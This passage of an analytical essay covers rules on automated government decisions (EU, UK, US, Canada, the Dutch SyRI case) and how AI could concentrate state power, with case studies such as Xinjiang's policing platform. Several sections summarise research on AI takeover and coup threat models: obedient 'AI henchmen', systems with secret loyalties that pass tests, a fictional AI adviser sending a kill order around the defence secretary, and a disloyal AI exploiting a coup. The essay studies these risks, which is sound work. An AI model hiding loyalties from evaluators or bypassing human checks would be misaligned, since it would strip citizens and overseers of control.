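The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents that position as a simplification of the rules. Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reports that the European Parliament had not adopted a position by 25 October and that its members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments. Negotiations cannot start until Parliament adopts one, so the existing Article 22 continues to apply. The argument over contracts matters mostly to banks, insurers and their customers. A benefit office would still need a law that authorises it to refuse people automatically.

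### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". This goes further than the Commission's proposal.

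Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations may generally take such decisions, even significant ones, if they inform the person, let her make representations and contest the result, and have a human intervene if she asks. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, still require either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or legal authority.

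The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new test on 31 March 2026. According to Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026), the ICO expects a reviewer to have real authority, understand what the automated result is based on, and be able to challenge or override it, so rubber-stamping does not qualify. The officials with 84 seconds have the authority, but they could hardly understand the basis of each score. The cleaner's refusal would therefore probably count as automated despite the signature, and the office would owe her all four safeguards.

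According to ICO guidance, a system can fall under the rules without using AI or complex algorithms, so a formula as simple as Robodebt's income averaging could qualify.

A good definition helps only if organisations apply it honestly to themselves. Chambers reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions. Inside Privacy adds that many of the employers had described their tools as decision support. The ICO (2026) also refers to inconsistent practice on meaningful human involvement in its draft impact assessment for the guidance. These findings mostly concern employers, and 30 is not a representative sample, but a benefit office has the same motive to describe its program as an aid to human decisions.

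The draft guidance offers a partial answer. As Slaughter and May reads it, organisations that cannot confidently identify which cases need safeguards should apply them to every decision. An office that followed this advice would give everybody a way to object, so it would not have to argue about whether 84 seconds is enough.

The Act could weaken the test for government in particular, because it lets a minister make regulations declaring certain kinds of human involvement to be meaningful, or not meaningful, if both Houses of Parliament approve. After a ruling against its benefit office, a government could therefore try to have officials' signatures count as meaningful involvement. Regulations could also raise the standard, for example by ruling out decisions that officials take without opening the file.

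The test also changes with the agency. The police may leave out the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided that they reconsider the decision as soon as they reasonably can, with a person meaningfully involved. The test is weakest for the intelligence services, whose decisions outsiders are least able to see. For them, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence" it. A decision that an officer merely rubber-stamps therefore does not count as entirely automated, and neither does one that takes effect at a set time unless an officer objects, even if no officer has ever objected.

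### Rules for systems that only advise

Some newer rules avoid the argument over "solely" by covering systems that advise officials as well as systems that decide. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, including those public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop them. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that organisations using these systems also have specific duties on the competence and training of the people who oversee them.

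An office cannot escape these duties by adding a signature, which is a clear advantage over Article 22. But the vendor could satisfy much of the oversight duty with a clear screen, a page of warnings and an override button, while the office still allowed officials 84 seconds. The Act does require the office to give its overseers the necessary authority and support. A court might decide that support includes time, though the text sets no minimum. The Act will also give people affected by many high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision, even when an official made the decision based on its output. This right would close much of the gap that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling left.

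The cleaner will have to wait for these protections. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards were not ready. Cooley (2026), another law firm, lists a later date of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act, that date was the final deadline for public-sector systems already in use when the duties began. If that rule still applies, an office already using its program when the duties begin in December 2027 could run it for almost three more years before it had to comply.

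The AI Act also excludes systems that only carry out rules people wrote. Robodebt would very probably have been excluded, and so might several of the other systems that did the most damage.

In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 sets rules for how federal agencies manage the uses of AI that the agencies label high-impact. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put the required practices in place. For each deployed high-impact system, agencies must report whether they tested it before deployment, assessed its impact, arranged an independent review and trained its operators, and whether it has a fail-safe and an appeal process.

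Here too, an official's signature does not exempt the agency, as long as the agency admits that the score is a principal basis for what its officials do. But most of the questions are multiple choice, and none covers how often officials overrule the system or how long they spend on a case. An agency with five exhausted officials could truthfully report that it had trained its operators and that claimants could appeal.

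The agency's chief AI officer may also waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency has to publish a summary and justification of each waiver, so outsiders can at least see that it has opted out. For systems it withholds from the public inventory, it publishes only the number of systems and waived requirements. A memorandum is an instruction from the White House to agencies, and does not by itself give the cleaner a right she could enforce in court.

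Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Departments complete a questionnaire, and the resulting score places the system on one of four levels. Level I is for brief, easily reversed effects, and level IV is for permanent ones. Duties such as giving reasons and obtaining an outside review become stricter as the level rises. The system may decide alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

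This grading makes more sense than a single rule for every decision, because people need more protection against wrongful deportation than against a wrongly delayed fishing licence. It also requires the rubber-stamping office to give the cleaner notice and reasons, even if its program is only an aid. The directive is weaker at the higher levels, where it relies on a final human decision, because an official who signs after 84 seconds formally meets that requirement. Das and colleagues point out that the questionnaire consists largely of fixed prompts, including one on whether the system has human oversight. A department could answer yes without having checked whether the oversight catches errors.

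### When the whole system is unlawful

Dutch campaigners challenged a government data system on different grounds, and won without having to prove who took the decisions. System Risk Indication (SyRI) let Dutch public bodies combine records on matters such as work, tax, benefits, housing and debts to look for possible fraud. A computer compared the combined records with a risk model. Analysts then examined the matches, and people who still seemed suspicious became the subject of a risk report. The authorities used SyRI mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. They did not automatically tell people about the reports, and they refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that cheats would adapt to it.

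On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud. But they could not check how the risk model worked or whether it discriminated, and people could not defend themselves against a report they did not know about. The judges therefore found that the law failed to strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy. The government did not appeal.

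The judges did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22. A report's significant effect on somebody's private life was enough for human rights purposes, even if officials investigated further before acting, so an official's signature would not have changed the outcome.

This makes human rights law the hardest of these rules to satisfy with token human approval, but also the least predictable. Although an agency can count the seconds its officials spend on a file, it cannot calculate in advance whether a court will find its system proportionate. The SyRI ruling came more than five years after the legislation took effect, when the system had already searched the records of whole neighbourhoods. Ending SyRI also did not stop Dutch authorities from profiling people in other ways, as the student grants case showed.

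### Whether strict rules slow down useful services

Critics of European data protection law think it already goes too far. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, blames regulators' "maximalist readings" of the law for making reform necessary, and complains that the governments' version of the Digital Omnibus would give the same regulators more power to interpret the law. In public services, claimants bear part of the burden of strict rules. If every refusal needs a proper human review, an office has to hire more staff or let people wait, even when their rent is due. A strict rule may even encourage reviewers to rubber-stamp decisions.

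The usual reply is that these laws allow automation if people have a working way to get mistakes corrected, and that such a remedy takes much less staff time than reviewing every decision. Suppose a program decides 100,000 claims a year and refuses 15,000 of them, 3,000 wrongly. If a third of the people refused ask for a review, and each review takes 20 minutes, the office needs about 1,670 hours a year. That is the work of just over one full-time official, compared with 21 to review every claim.

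The reply is convincing about cost, but it holds only if the people who were wrongly refused are the ones who complain. Even if half of them asked for a review, the other 1,500 would get nothing. Some who ask may still lose, as in South Africa, where the rules kept new evidence out of appeals. An audit can find many of the errors that complaints miss. In this example, those 1,500 people account for 15% of the 10,000 unchallenged refusals, so checking a random 300 would take 100 hours and turn up about 45 mistakes, more than enough to show that the office has to look at the rest.

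None of the rules described here clearly requires this check of uncontested decisions. It would be a better use of an official's time than signing a refusal every 84 seconds, and it would not delay any payments.

The speed of a review still matters. If it takes three months and the cleaner's landlord evicts her after two, winning will not get her flat back. The office could keep paying her until the review is over, though it might lose some money to people who were not entitled to it. If it will not, there is a good case for a law requiring an official to read her file before the refusal takes effect.

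## How automation could concentrate power in government

Several writers fear that automation could concentrate power by removing the officials who review individual cases, because those officials can also resist orders. Suppose a minister tells the benefit office to stop paying everyone who signed a petition against the government. Some officials would object, others would delay, and one might call a newspaper. A program connected to the payments system would stop the money that night. The writers' argument has several steps, any of which could fail, and a government can take some of them without the rest.

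### Why rulers depend on their staff

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that those people can question orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, likewise writes in an essay that humans "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be" (quoted in Truex, *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*).

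*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists what makes American officials resist a president. The law protects officials who refuse to break it, and a later administration may prosecute those who break it. Officials also have their own moral and political commitments. They can also leak information. The public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up.

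It usually takes many people to stop a ruler's unlawful operation by refusing to take part, because the ruler can replace them with anyone willing to do the job, but a single person can expose it by leaking. If the operation needs 200 people, and each independently has a 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is about 98%.

However, officials often go along with bad orders. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that Robodebt conflicted with the law, and the scheme still ran for more than four years. Everyone in a department can also stay silent out of fear, and then adding more people does little to increase the risk of a leak.

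### Replacing the people who might refuse

To remove this check, a government would need systems that can do the work and will follow orders that many people would refuse. It would also need to leave very few people who know what is happening. In the example, cutting an operation from 200 people to 100 still leaves an 87% chance of exposure, while cutting it to ten lowers the chance to 18%. A government that automates half of its police work therefore gains little secrecy, because most of the gain comes when only a handful of people are left.

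In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe et al. (2025) use "AI henchmen" to mean systems that are loyal to their user and have no aversion to breaking the law. A henchman might avoid a crime that would get its user caught, but would commit one that served its user's interests overall. It would have no selfish reason to testify in return for a lighter sentence, and its user might be able to erase its memory.

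Government AI systems need not obey every order. Developers already train commercial models to refuse some requests, though a determined government could use a model it can modify. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter expect government systems to be optimised for obedience unless the law requires otherwise. They concede that AI has not yet fundamentally changed how the American executive works, so such a change is still a forecast.

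### Finding people and changing every decision

Automated systems that carry out any order are of little use for punishing people who signed a petition until the government knows which of them receive benefits. If the petition has 5,000 names and a clerk needs half an hour to trace each one through paper files, the search takes 2,500 hours, and the clerk will know its purpose. If the petition and the benefit records share an identity number, a computer can match them in seconds. The government needs reliable identifiers, permission to join the records or a way to do so without it, and something to take away, such as a benefit or a licence.

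Linked records also make it cheaper to enforce every rule against everybody. Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that legislators set harsh penalties assuming that prosecutors will ignore most minor breaches. If a rule carries a $500 fine and the authorities catch 1% of breaches, a breach costs $5 on average. If they catch every breach, it costs $500, a hundredfold increase that nobody voted for. A ruler might prefer to search only critics' records, since universal enforcement would anger supporters too.

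Even a president with full legal authority has trouble controlling a large bureaucracy. Rozenshtein recalls Harry Truman's prediction that Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the White House saying "Do this! Do that!" and nothing would happen. Rozenshtein estimates that a president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, while nearly three million employees handle the rest. He imagines training a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then using it to check every memo and draft rule against what the president would probably want. If all agencies used the same model, one update could change decisions in all of them.

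Rozenshtein thinks today's technology is good enough to advise officials on what the president would want, but the evidence is thin. His real-world example is the Department of Government Efficiency, which used a version of Meta's Llama model to classify federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. Sorting replies is much easier than predicting a president's view on a wetlands permit. Officials might also ignore the model's advice unless somebody monitored them.

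Some people would welcome such a model because voters elect the president but not the officials who resist. Rozenshtein rejects this argument, saying that friction in the bureaucracy may protect people from tyranny. The democratic argument also has a flaw, because the president has no view on most of the questions that officials settle. The model's guesses on those questions would carry presidential authority even though no elected person had decided anything.

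Central control becomes more dangerous when automated systems act faster than courts. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter warn that people would increasingly have to rely on after-the-fact compensation, which is especially hard to win from the federal government.

### Power for vendors and engineers

A ruler who replaces officials with software still depends on the people who build and maintain it, but they are far fewer than the officials they replace, and some work for private companies. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) cites a 2021 statement by the chief technology officer of Palantir, a data analysis company, that its mission was to become "the US government's central operating system". Trade secrecy can hide such a company's methods from the public, and governments may welcome that secrecy when they use the systems to monitor their own citizens.

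A vendor gains power over a government only if the government cannot easily inspect or replace the software. If moving a benefit office to another supplier would take three years, the current supplier can raise its prices or resist changes that a minister wants. An engineer authorized to alter the live system may have more immediate power than the vendor or the minister. This spreads power among several people instead of giving it all to one ruler, but none of them necessarily has to answer to claimants.

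The same dependence could make it harder for an elected government to change course. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* raises this worry from the political right. Even a new minister who can dismiss obstructive officials has to keep a program that pays a million people until something else can pay them.

Veitch argues that autonomous AI is becoming a form of power that neither democratic nor authoritarian states can hold to account. This claim is too strong for the systems most governments use now. European courts have held credit-scoring companies accountable for their scores, and an Arkansas judge stopped the state from using a formula to set hours of care. The claim is more plausible for future networks of agents that operate across borders without an identifiable owner.

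### States that no longer need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues think that governments could stop responding to citizens without anybody planning it. States have needed people to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and obey most laws voluntarily, which has given rulers a reason to educate people and share some power with them. They say that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education and the rule of law, and that this helped bring about democracy two generations later. "Rentier states" need their citizens less because they live largely on income such as oil revenue, which they can use to keep the loyalty of elites and soldiers.

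Advanced AI could put many more states in that position. If AI systems did most of the work, governments would collect most of their taxes from the profits, and would lose less money by neglecting schools or ignoring a strike. They could also manage with fewer soldiers and police. Each ministry might automate simply because software was cheaper or a rival country had already done it.

The early results of automation could look good, with less crime and better services. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft laws and interpret existing ones, and citizens would find it harder to change anything. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, the state would no longer protect even people's basic freedom.

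This version assumes that AI will replace most human labour and that votes will lose their force once voters have little economic importance. Pensioners are some evidence against the second assumption, since most no longer work but governments still court them. So is Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But pensioners' votes matter because officials count them honestly and soldiers accept the winner. A democracy might survive for a long time after its citizens lost their economic importance, but still be in danger if it also automated its officials and soldiers.

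Paying everyone an income from taxes on AI profits would replace lost wages, but it would also make citizens depend on the state for money while the state depended less on them. Much of the country would then have an income that a change in a program could stop.

### Seizing power with AI

A small group might also use AI to seize power. Coups normally need many soldiers and officials to take part, or at least not to resist. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI more capable than people could let a few conspirators, or even one person, succeed without their cooperation, including in an established democracy.

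They describe three routes. A political or military leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal to the leader personally. The head of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty, such as military robots that pass the army's tests and later take part in a coup. Or a few officials or executives could keep an AI for themselves that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons development, and use it to gain power until they can seize the rest.

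The first two routes require systems that can use or direct force on a large scale, and all three require that other people fail to notice or cannot respond in time. A secret loyalty must also survive testing and later updates, and exclusive access must last long enough to be useful. These conditions are hard to meet, though a plotter who already leads a government starts with much of what is needed.

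*Law-Following AI* contains a fictional example set in 2032, in which a president who is losing an election tells an AI adviser to have her opponent killed. The adviser passes the order to a team of military hacking agents without going through the defence secretary, who might have refused. It can do this because some AI advisers are allowed to send orders directly down the chain of command, so that the president keeps control of the armed forces if the defence secretary cannot be reached in a crisis.

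### Rule through machines and loss of control to them

In these coups, AI does what the plotters want. AI could also pursue aims that no person gave it and resist attempts to stop it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists takeover by people who control advanced AI separately from takeover by AI itself. Gradual disempowerment fits neither description well, because people in general could lose influence even while every system did its assigned task.

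Training a system to obey more reliably reduces the risk that it will act on its own, but also makes it more useful to a dictator. Training it to refuse harmful orders helps prevent that misuse, but a system that refuses too readily may be hard to correct when its own judgement is wrong.

A reader's comment on an online post about *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that coup plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it. An attempted coup could therefore also give a disloyal AI system its best opportunity to take over.

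A government can delegate decisions without losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that people may still be able to make the important decisions, replace the system and revise the arrangement. A parliament could test this by requiring the benefit office to pay claimants for a week without its main program. If no one in the office still knows how to do that, the right to switch the program off has little practical use.

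### Autocrats with bad information

Critics doubt that rulers would learn as much from linked data as the argument assumes. People who fear punishment hide their views, which leaves a model with fewer honest examples. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, and tested it with an AI experiment and data on censorship in China. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the AI was less accurate at censorship where there had already been more censorship and repression. Its performance fell further in crises, when people reveal their real views and a ruler most needs the system to work.

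More data did not easily solve the problem, but data from freer countries helped. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that governments might train censorship systems on posts from platforms such as X and Facebook, but cautions that this also has limits.

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) write that officials and vendors also distort the data. A local official may under-report unrest to look competent or exaggerate threats to look vigilant, and a vendor may overstate how reliable its product is. Central systems can also give local officials new powers. In Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned bank depositors' Covid health codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest.

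Anastasopoulos and Lian also apply the arithmetic of rare events to dissent. If ten people in a million are real threats and a system is 99% accurate, it will flag about ten real threats and 10,000 innocent people. They conclude that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach".

A very repressive police state is possible, even if a perfect one may not be. If checking each flag takes one working day, about 45 investigators could check 10,000 flags in a year, which many police forces could afford. AI agents might do much of the work faster, and a ruler may not care much about innocent people. The resentment that false accusations cause is probably a bigger obstacle than the workload. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that AI works much better for identifying people the state already suspects than for predicting who will become a threat.

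The information problem therefore weakens the claim that linked data gives a government knowledge of its population. It does much less to weaken the claim that automation removes people who could refuse orders, because the minister with a list of petitioners already knows whom to punish. Molly Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, told Truex that AI may make a government less reliant on people whose incentives differ from its own. Roberts also expects citizens to adapt and use the same technology to fight back.

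Rulers may have reason to distrust AI systems as well as human officials. A system may misinterpret an order, and a ruler who cannot inspect it cannot be sure it wasn't built to serve its maker. A cautious ruler would keep some people to supervise it, and so would still partly depend on them. But rulers have trusted disloyal generals before, and a persuasive vendor may lead them to trust software they shouldn't.

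### Software that restrains officials

Automation can also limit the power of officials. A program can leave clerks less room for favouritism and record every change to a claim. Kulveit and colleagues name reduced low-level corruption as one benefit of an AI-run state. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether developers could design government AI to comply automatically with court orders, or to report abuses to Congress.

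These benefits go mainly to whoever sets the rules and can read the records. A ruler may welcome a system that stops clerks from stealing and still direct a large contract to a friend. A log of the search that matched petitioners with benefit records could be evidence in court, but the minister could have it deleted if the ministry held the only copy. The same log could help the minister find the official who told the press about the search. Automation is therefore more likely to restrain the powerful if a court or an independent auditor holds a copy of the records and can act on them.

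### Safeguards and their costs

Because the argument has separate steps, a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

| Step | Safeguard | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people can refuse or leak | Keep people in posts that control force and payments, and protect them if they refuse unlawful orders | Higher staff costs, and some officials will obstruct lawful policies |
| Linked data exposes individuals | Keep databases separate and require approval for each link | More forms for claimants and some undetected fraud |
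| One change affects every decision | Require several independent bodies to approve major changes, and introduce them in stages | Slower corrections when the program is wrong |
| Systems obey any order | Build systems that refuse unlawful orders | Mistaken refusals, and disputes about what the law means |
| A vendor or small group controls the technology | Use several suppliers, audit for hidden loyalties and share access to the best models | Higher prices, and more people with access to dangerous capabilities |

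A government can keep its databases separate without making the cleaner post her payslips again. The benefit office could ask the tax authority whether her income is below the limit and receive only "yes" or "no". But a government that can join the databases by decree can quickly remove this protection, and Rozenshtein warns that surveillance introduced in an emergency tends to remain.

Requiring several bodies to approve a change helps prevent abuse only if the bodies are independent. If each of three bodies would approve an unlawful change one time in ten, and they decide independently, all three would approve it one time in a thousand. If one president appoints all three, the chance could be close to one in ten. Requiring more approvals also makes delays more likely. If each body is late with 5% of urgent requests, independently of the others, about 14% of urgent corrections will be late.

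Systems that refuse unlawful orders would most directly address the loss of human refusal, but they need to recognise such orders. A system might refuse to stop benefits for people on a minister's list headed "petitioners", but comply if the same list were headed "suspected fraud". *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that many laws rely on human concepts such as intent, which do not apply straightforwardly to AI. Somebody also has to decide which interpretation of the law the system follows, and a ruler would want the government's own lawyers to make that decision.

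Few rulers will adopt these limits willingly. *Law-Following AI* describes each built-in legal constraint as "a tax on the principal's goals", where the principal is whoever gives the orders. Rozenshtein points out that an American president can veto limits on presidential power. Congress also controls spending, and O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter want research on how far it could attach conditions to the AI that agencies buy. For example, it could refuse to fund a payments system unless an independent auditor receives the system's logs. That condition would be much easier to impose before the agency depends on the system to pay people.

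## How democratic and authoritarian states have used data systems for control

Governments have already used data systems to find protesters, religious believers and suspected militants, so some of the fears about concentrated power can be checked against events. It is hard to tell what difference the software made. With a new system, police may detain people they would otherwise have left alone, detain the same people with less effort, or carry on much as before.

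### Six systems in six countries

Sania and colleagues compared Amsterdam's Smart Check with five other systems. Flock Safety, an American company, sells a network of number-plate cameras. British police have vans with live facial recognition. Israel's military used Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Passengers on the Moscow metro can pay with their faces through Sfera. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform helps police in Xinjiang, a region in western China, choose whom to investigate.

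The researchers followed each system through ten stages: the original idea, the public justification, procurement, design, links to other systems, testing, launch, oversight, safeguards and current state. Their sources were journalists' investigations, technical audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and testimony. They looked for features that enable any of six characteristics of authoritarianism.

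| Characteristic | Meaning | Found in these democracies | Found in these autocracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive capacity | The executive controls force and other means of compulsion | US, UK, Israel | China, Russia |
| Accountability erosion | Oversight weakens or disappears | US, UK, Israel | Russia |
| Symbolic safeguards | Safeguards exist but nobody enforces them | US, Israel | None |
| Information control | The state monopolises or manipulates information, including by invasive surveillance | None | China, Russia |
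| Anticipatory repression | The state coerces or intimidates people in advance | None | China, Russia |
| Boundary control | The state shuts particular groups out of rights and politics | Netherlands, Israel | China |

American police have to record why they search the number-plate data, but many give reasons too vague to be any use to an auditor. Businesses and residents' associations own the data their cameras collect, and informal sharing has let federal agencies get around state laws. Israel's military says that analysts check each of Lavender's targets against legal criteria. Sania and colleagues cite investigative reports that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the target was male, although the system had an error rate of about 10%. This check cannot catch a man the system has mistaken for a militant.

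By 2022, Moscow police had detained 141 residents for protesting after Sfera identified them. They also arrested past protesters pre-emptively before major holidays. Sfera probably made this repression easier but did not cause it. Russian police arrested protesters long before the metro had face payments, but a camera at a ticket barrier can find people whom officers would otherwise have had to wait for outside their homes. Lavender's effect is harder to judge. The war had other causes, but a system that supplies names faster than analysts can examine them may increase the number of attacks as well as reduce the work behind each one.

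Sania and colleagues expected the enabling features to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies and concluded that they did not, but their results are more mixed. They found information control and anticipatory repression only in China and Russia, and symbolic safeguards only in the United States and Israel, perhaps because safeguards can be ignored only where they exist. The two groups overlap mostly in their linked databases and weak checks on police and soldiers.

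Six systems are too few to show how common these practices are, especially as the researchers chose systems with enough public documents in English. They also looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left features that restrain them to later research. A search like that will find something in almost any large police system. The headings are broad enough that boundary control includes both software built to recognise Uyghur faces and Smart Check, which is listed for "encoding of protected group characteristics" though the model did not use nationality.

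### What the Xinjiang platform collects and flags

Since late 2016 the Chinese government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites credible estimates that the authorities were holding up to one million people in "political education" camps, out of a Turkic Muslim population of 13 million. The report describes the mobile app through which officials communicate with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineered a 2017 version of the app. The investigators could not log in or examine the central system, so the findings show what the app told officials to do much more clearly than how the central system chose people.

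The platform collects data from street cameras, checkpoints, the visitor registers of housing estates and schools, and devices that pick up the identifying addresses of nearby phones. It also tracks electricity use, visits to petrol stations and probably parcel deliveries. Officials add what they learn on the street and in people's homes, such as a person's blood type or the colour of their car. The platform links all this to the person's national identity number.

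The app lists 36 types of people for special attention, including those who have returned from abroad, collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm", stopped using a smartphone, or seldom use their front door. It also treats 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious. Much of its logic seems to be simple rules, such as "if the driver is not the car's registered owner, investigate". In this respect the platform is closer to Robodebt's formula than to a learned model, though Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the central system also uses more sophisticated methods.

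When the system flags someone, an official receives an "investigative mission" on their phone. The official finds and questions the person, may search the person's phone, and sends back a form. Officials then evaluate the person and decide whether to detain them. China's constitution requires prosecutors or a court to approve arrests, but neither seems to have taken part.

Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture that gives the reason for each detention. One woman, "Ms. T", was listed as having "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. The researchers rang the number and her sister answered. The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10% of the detentions, and did not accuse even those detainees of violence.

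### What officials did with the flags

In 2019 ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, published leaked government documents showing that the platform produced 24,412 names of "suspicious persons" in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Police sent 15,683 of these people to camps and formally arrested another 706, together about two thirds of the list. The Irish Times' *China Cables* adds that 2,096 came under preventive surveillance. Officials could not find some of the others, and some were dead people whose identity cards someone else was using. Of those who were interned, arrested or put under surveillance, 89% were interned or arrested.

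The Chinese embassy in London called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news" and described the camps as vocational training centres that prevent terrorism. A specialist in classified Chinese documents judged them authentic.

The same specialist, James Mulvenon, told ICIJ that the platform substitutes artificial intelligence for human judgement. The figures are consistent with that view but do not prove it, since a high rate of agreement can have other causes, such as arrest quotas. A local official told Human Rights Watch that each area had a quota, and that officials began to fill it with people who drank, argued with neighbours or were lazy. ICIJ mentions later reports that police in some villages had orders to round up nearly 40% of adults. When superiors fix the number of detainees in advance, software can influence who goes to the camps but has little effect on the total.

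The political leadership therefore caused the repression, and the platform helped to carry it out. The platform probably affected who was detained in some cases, because a village official would have had trouble learning about Ms. T's four phone calls without it. It also gave police a reason for each detention. According to the leaked documents, police were to detain people unless they could rule out suspicion, so the burden of proof fell on the person flagged, much as it did on Dutch parents labelled high-risk.

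The platform made a great deal of work for officials rather than replacing them. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 party and state employees to visit people's homes, and the app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks. The official whom Human Rights Watch interviewed said that nobody could finish all the checks properly. Officers came to mark people as suspicious only rarely, and often asked leading questions instead. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in his fields, and record that all was well when he said yes. Human review had become a formality, but this now protected people. One interview cannot show how widespread this was, but a ruler who automated the visits too would remove this kind of quiet resistance, or fatigue.

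### The ideas behind smart governance

Xinjiang is an extreme case of a wider policy that China calls "smart governance", the use of algorithms, AI and big data in public security, the courts and other parts of social control. *Smart Governance in China's Political-Legal System* (Papagianneas, 2023) traces the policy's appeal to the Communist Party's ideology and looks for the same ideas in 120 Chinese academic articles.

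One idea is that the right education can change anybody's values, which gives the state a reason to measure behaviour, compare it with a model and correct the difference. Another is that society follows objective laws, so a decision is "scientific" when it rests on precise measurement. In 2019 Cui Yadong, a former president of Shanghai's high court, claimed that AI would turn justice into a real science. Under the party's Leninism, a vanguard should interpret the measurements. Papagianneas (2024), in *Smart courts, smart justice?*, describes the result as a feedback loop. The party collects complaints, petitions and survey answers from the public and adjusts its policies, but controls what people may propose. The loop resembles those Stafford Beer and O'Reilly proposed, though O'Reilly wanted an elected legislature to set its goals.

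The courts' version of this policy integrates them with digital platforms that automate particular judicial tasks. Papagianneas cites research that gives more practical reasons for the policy's popularity. Court leaders gain information about their judges and control over them, while judges get a lighter workload and can pass responsibility for a decision to the software. If a program warns the court's president whenever a sentence departs from those in similar cases, a judge who thinks a thief deserves leniency must justify it to a superior, but need not justify the usual sentence. Such a program could reduce bribery and arbitrary sentencing, but it would also help the party see which judges depart from the expected result.

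The academic articles show which justifications Chinese scholars find persuasive or safe to publish, but they are weaker evidence of why officials bought the technology. American courts adopted risk scores without Marxist justifications, which suggests that saving labour and supervising staff explain much of the technology's appeal. Chinese opinion also varies. Scholars debate the ethics of automation, and the government has passed laws on personal information and recommendation algorithms. In one survey, most internet users welcomed algorithms in the courts, but people seeking legal aid were more divided.

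### Social credit is not one score

China's social credit system is a loose collection of blacklists, records on companies and local schemes. It does not give each citizen a single national score that rises and falls with their behaviour, though foreign accounts often say it does. Its best-known part is a blacklist run by the Supreme People's Court, mainly of people who have not obeyed a judgment, for example by failing to pay a debt. People on it can lose the right to buy plane tickets. Some cities have experimented with points for residents, but these do not add up to a national total, and the credit scores of private payment companies are separate. Sania and colleagues repeat the common picture of a single score when they give social credit as an example of "behavioral scoring".

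A court blacklist can be harsh and can contain mistakes, but it has a stated ground for entry and a stated penalty. The Xinjiang platform had neither. The two systems also seem to have had little connection. To test whether the Aksu list was genuine, Human Rights Watch compared nearly 200 identity numbers from it with the court's blacklist, and only two matched.

### Singapore's missing figures

Singapore shows how a government can use data to limit dissent without flagging individuals. One party has governed since independence in 1965, holding elections and basing much of its claim to rule on competence and economic results. For *Closed by Default*, Teo (2026) interviewed 21 activists, academics and journalists in 2022 about how they find and use data on the country.

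They described official data as "closed by default". The government publishes detailed figures on vehicle registrations, but its crime statistics merge categories and cover mismatched years. Some important figures appear only as images or PDF files, which computers cannot easily analyse. Officials often ignore requests for more data or refuse them without giving a reason, and one academic said that colleagues gradually learn not to ask.

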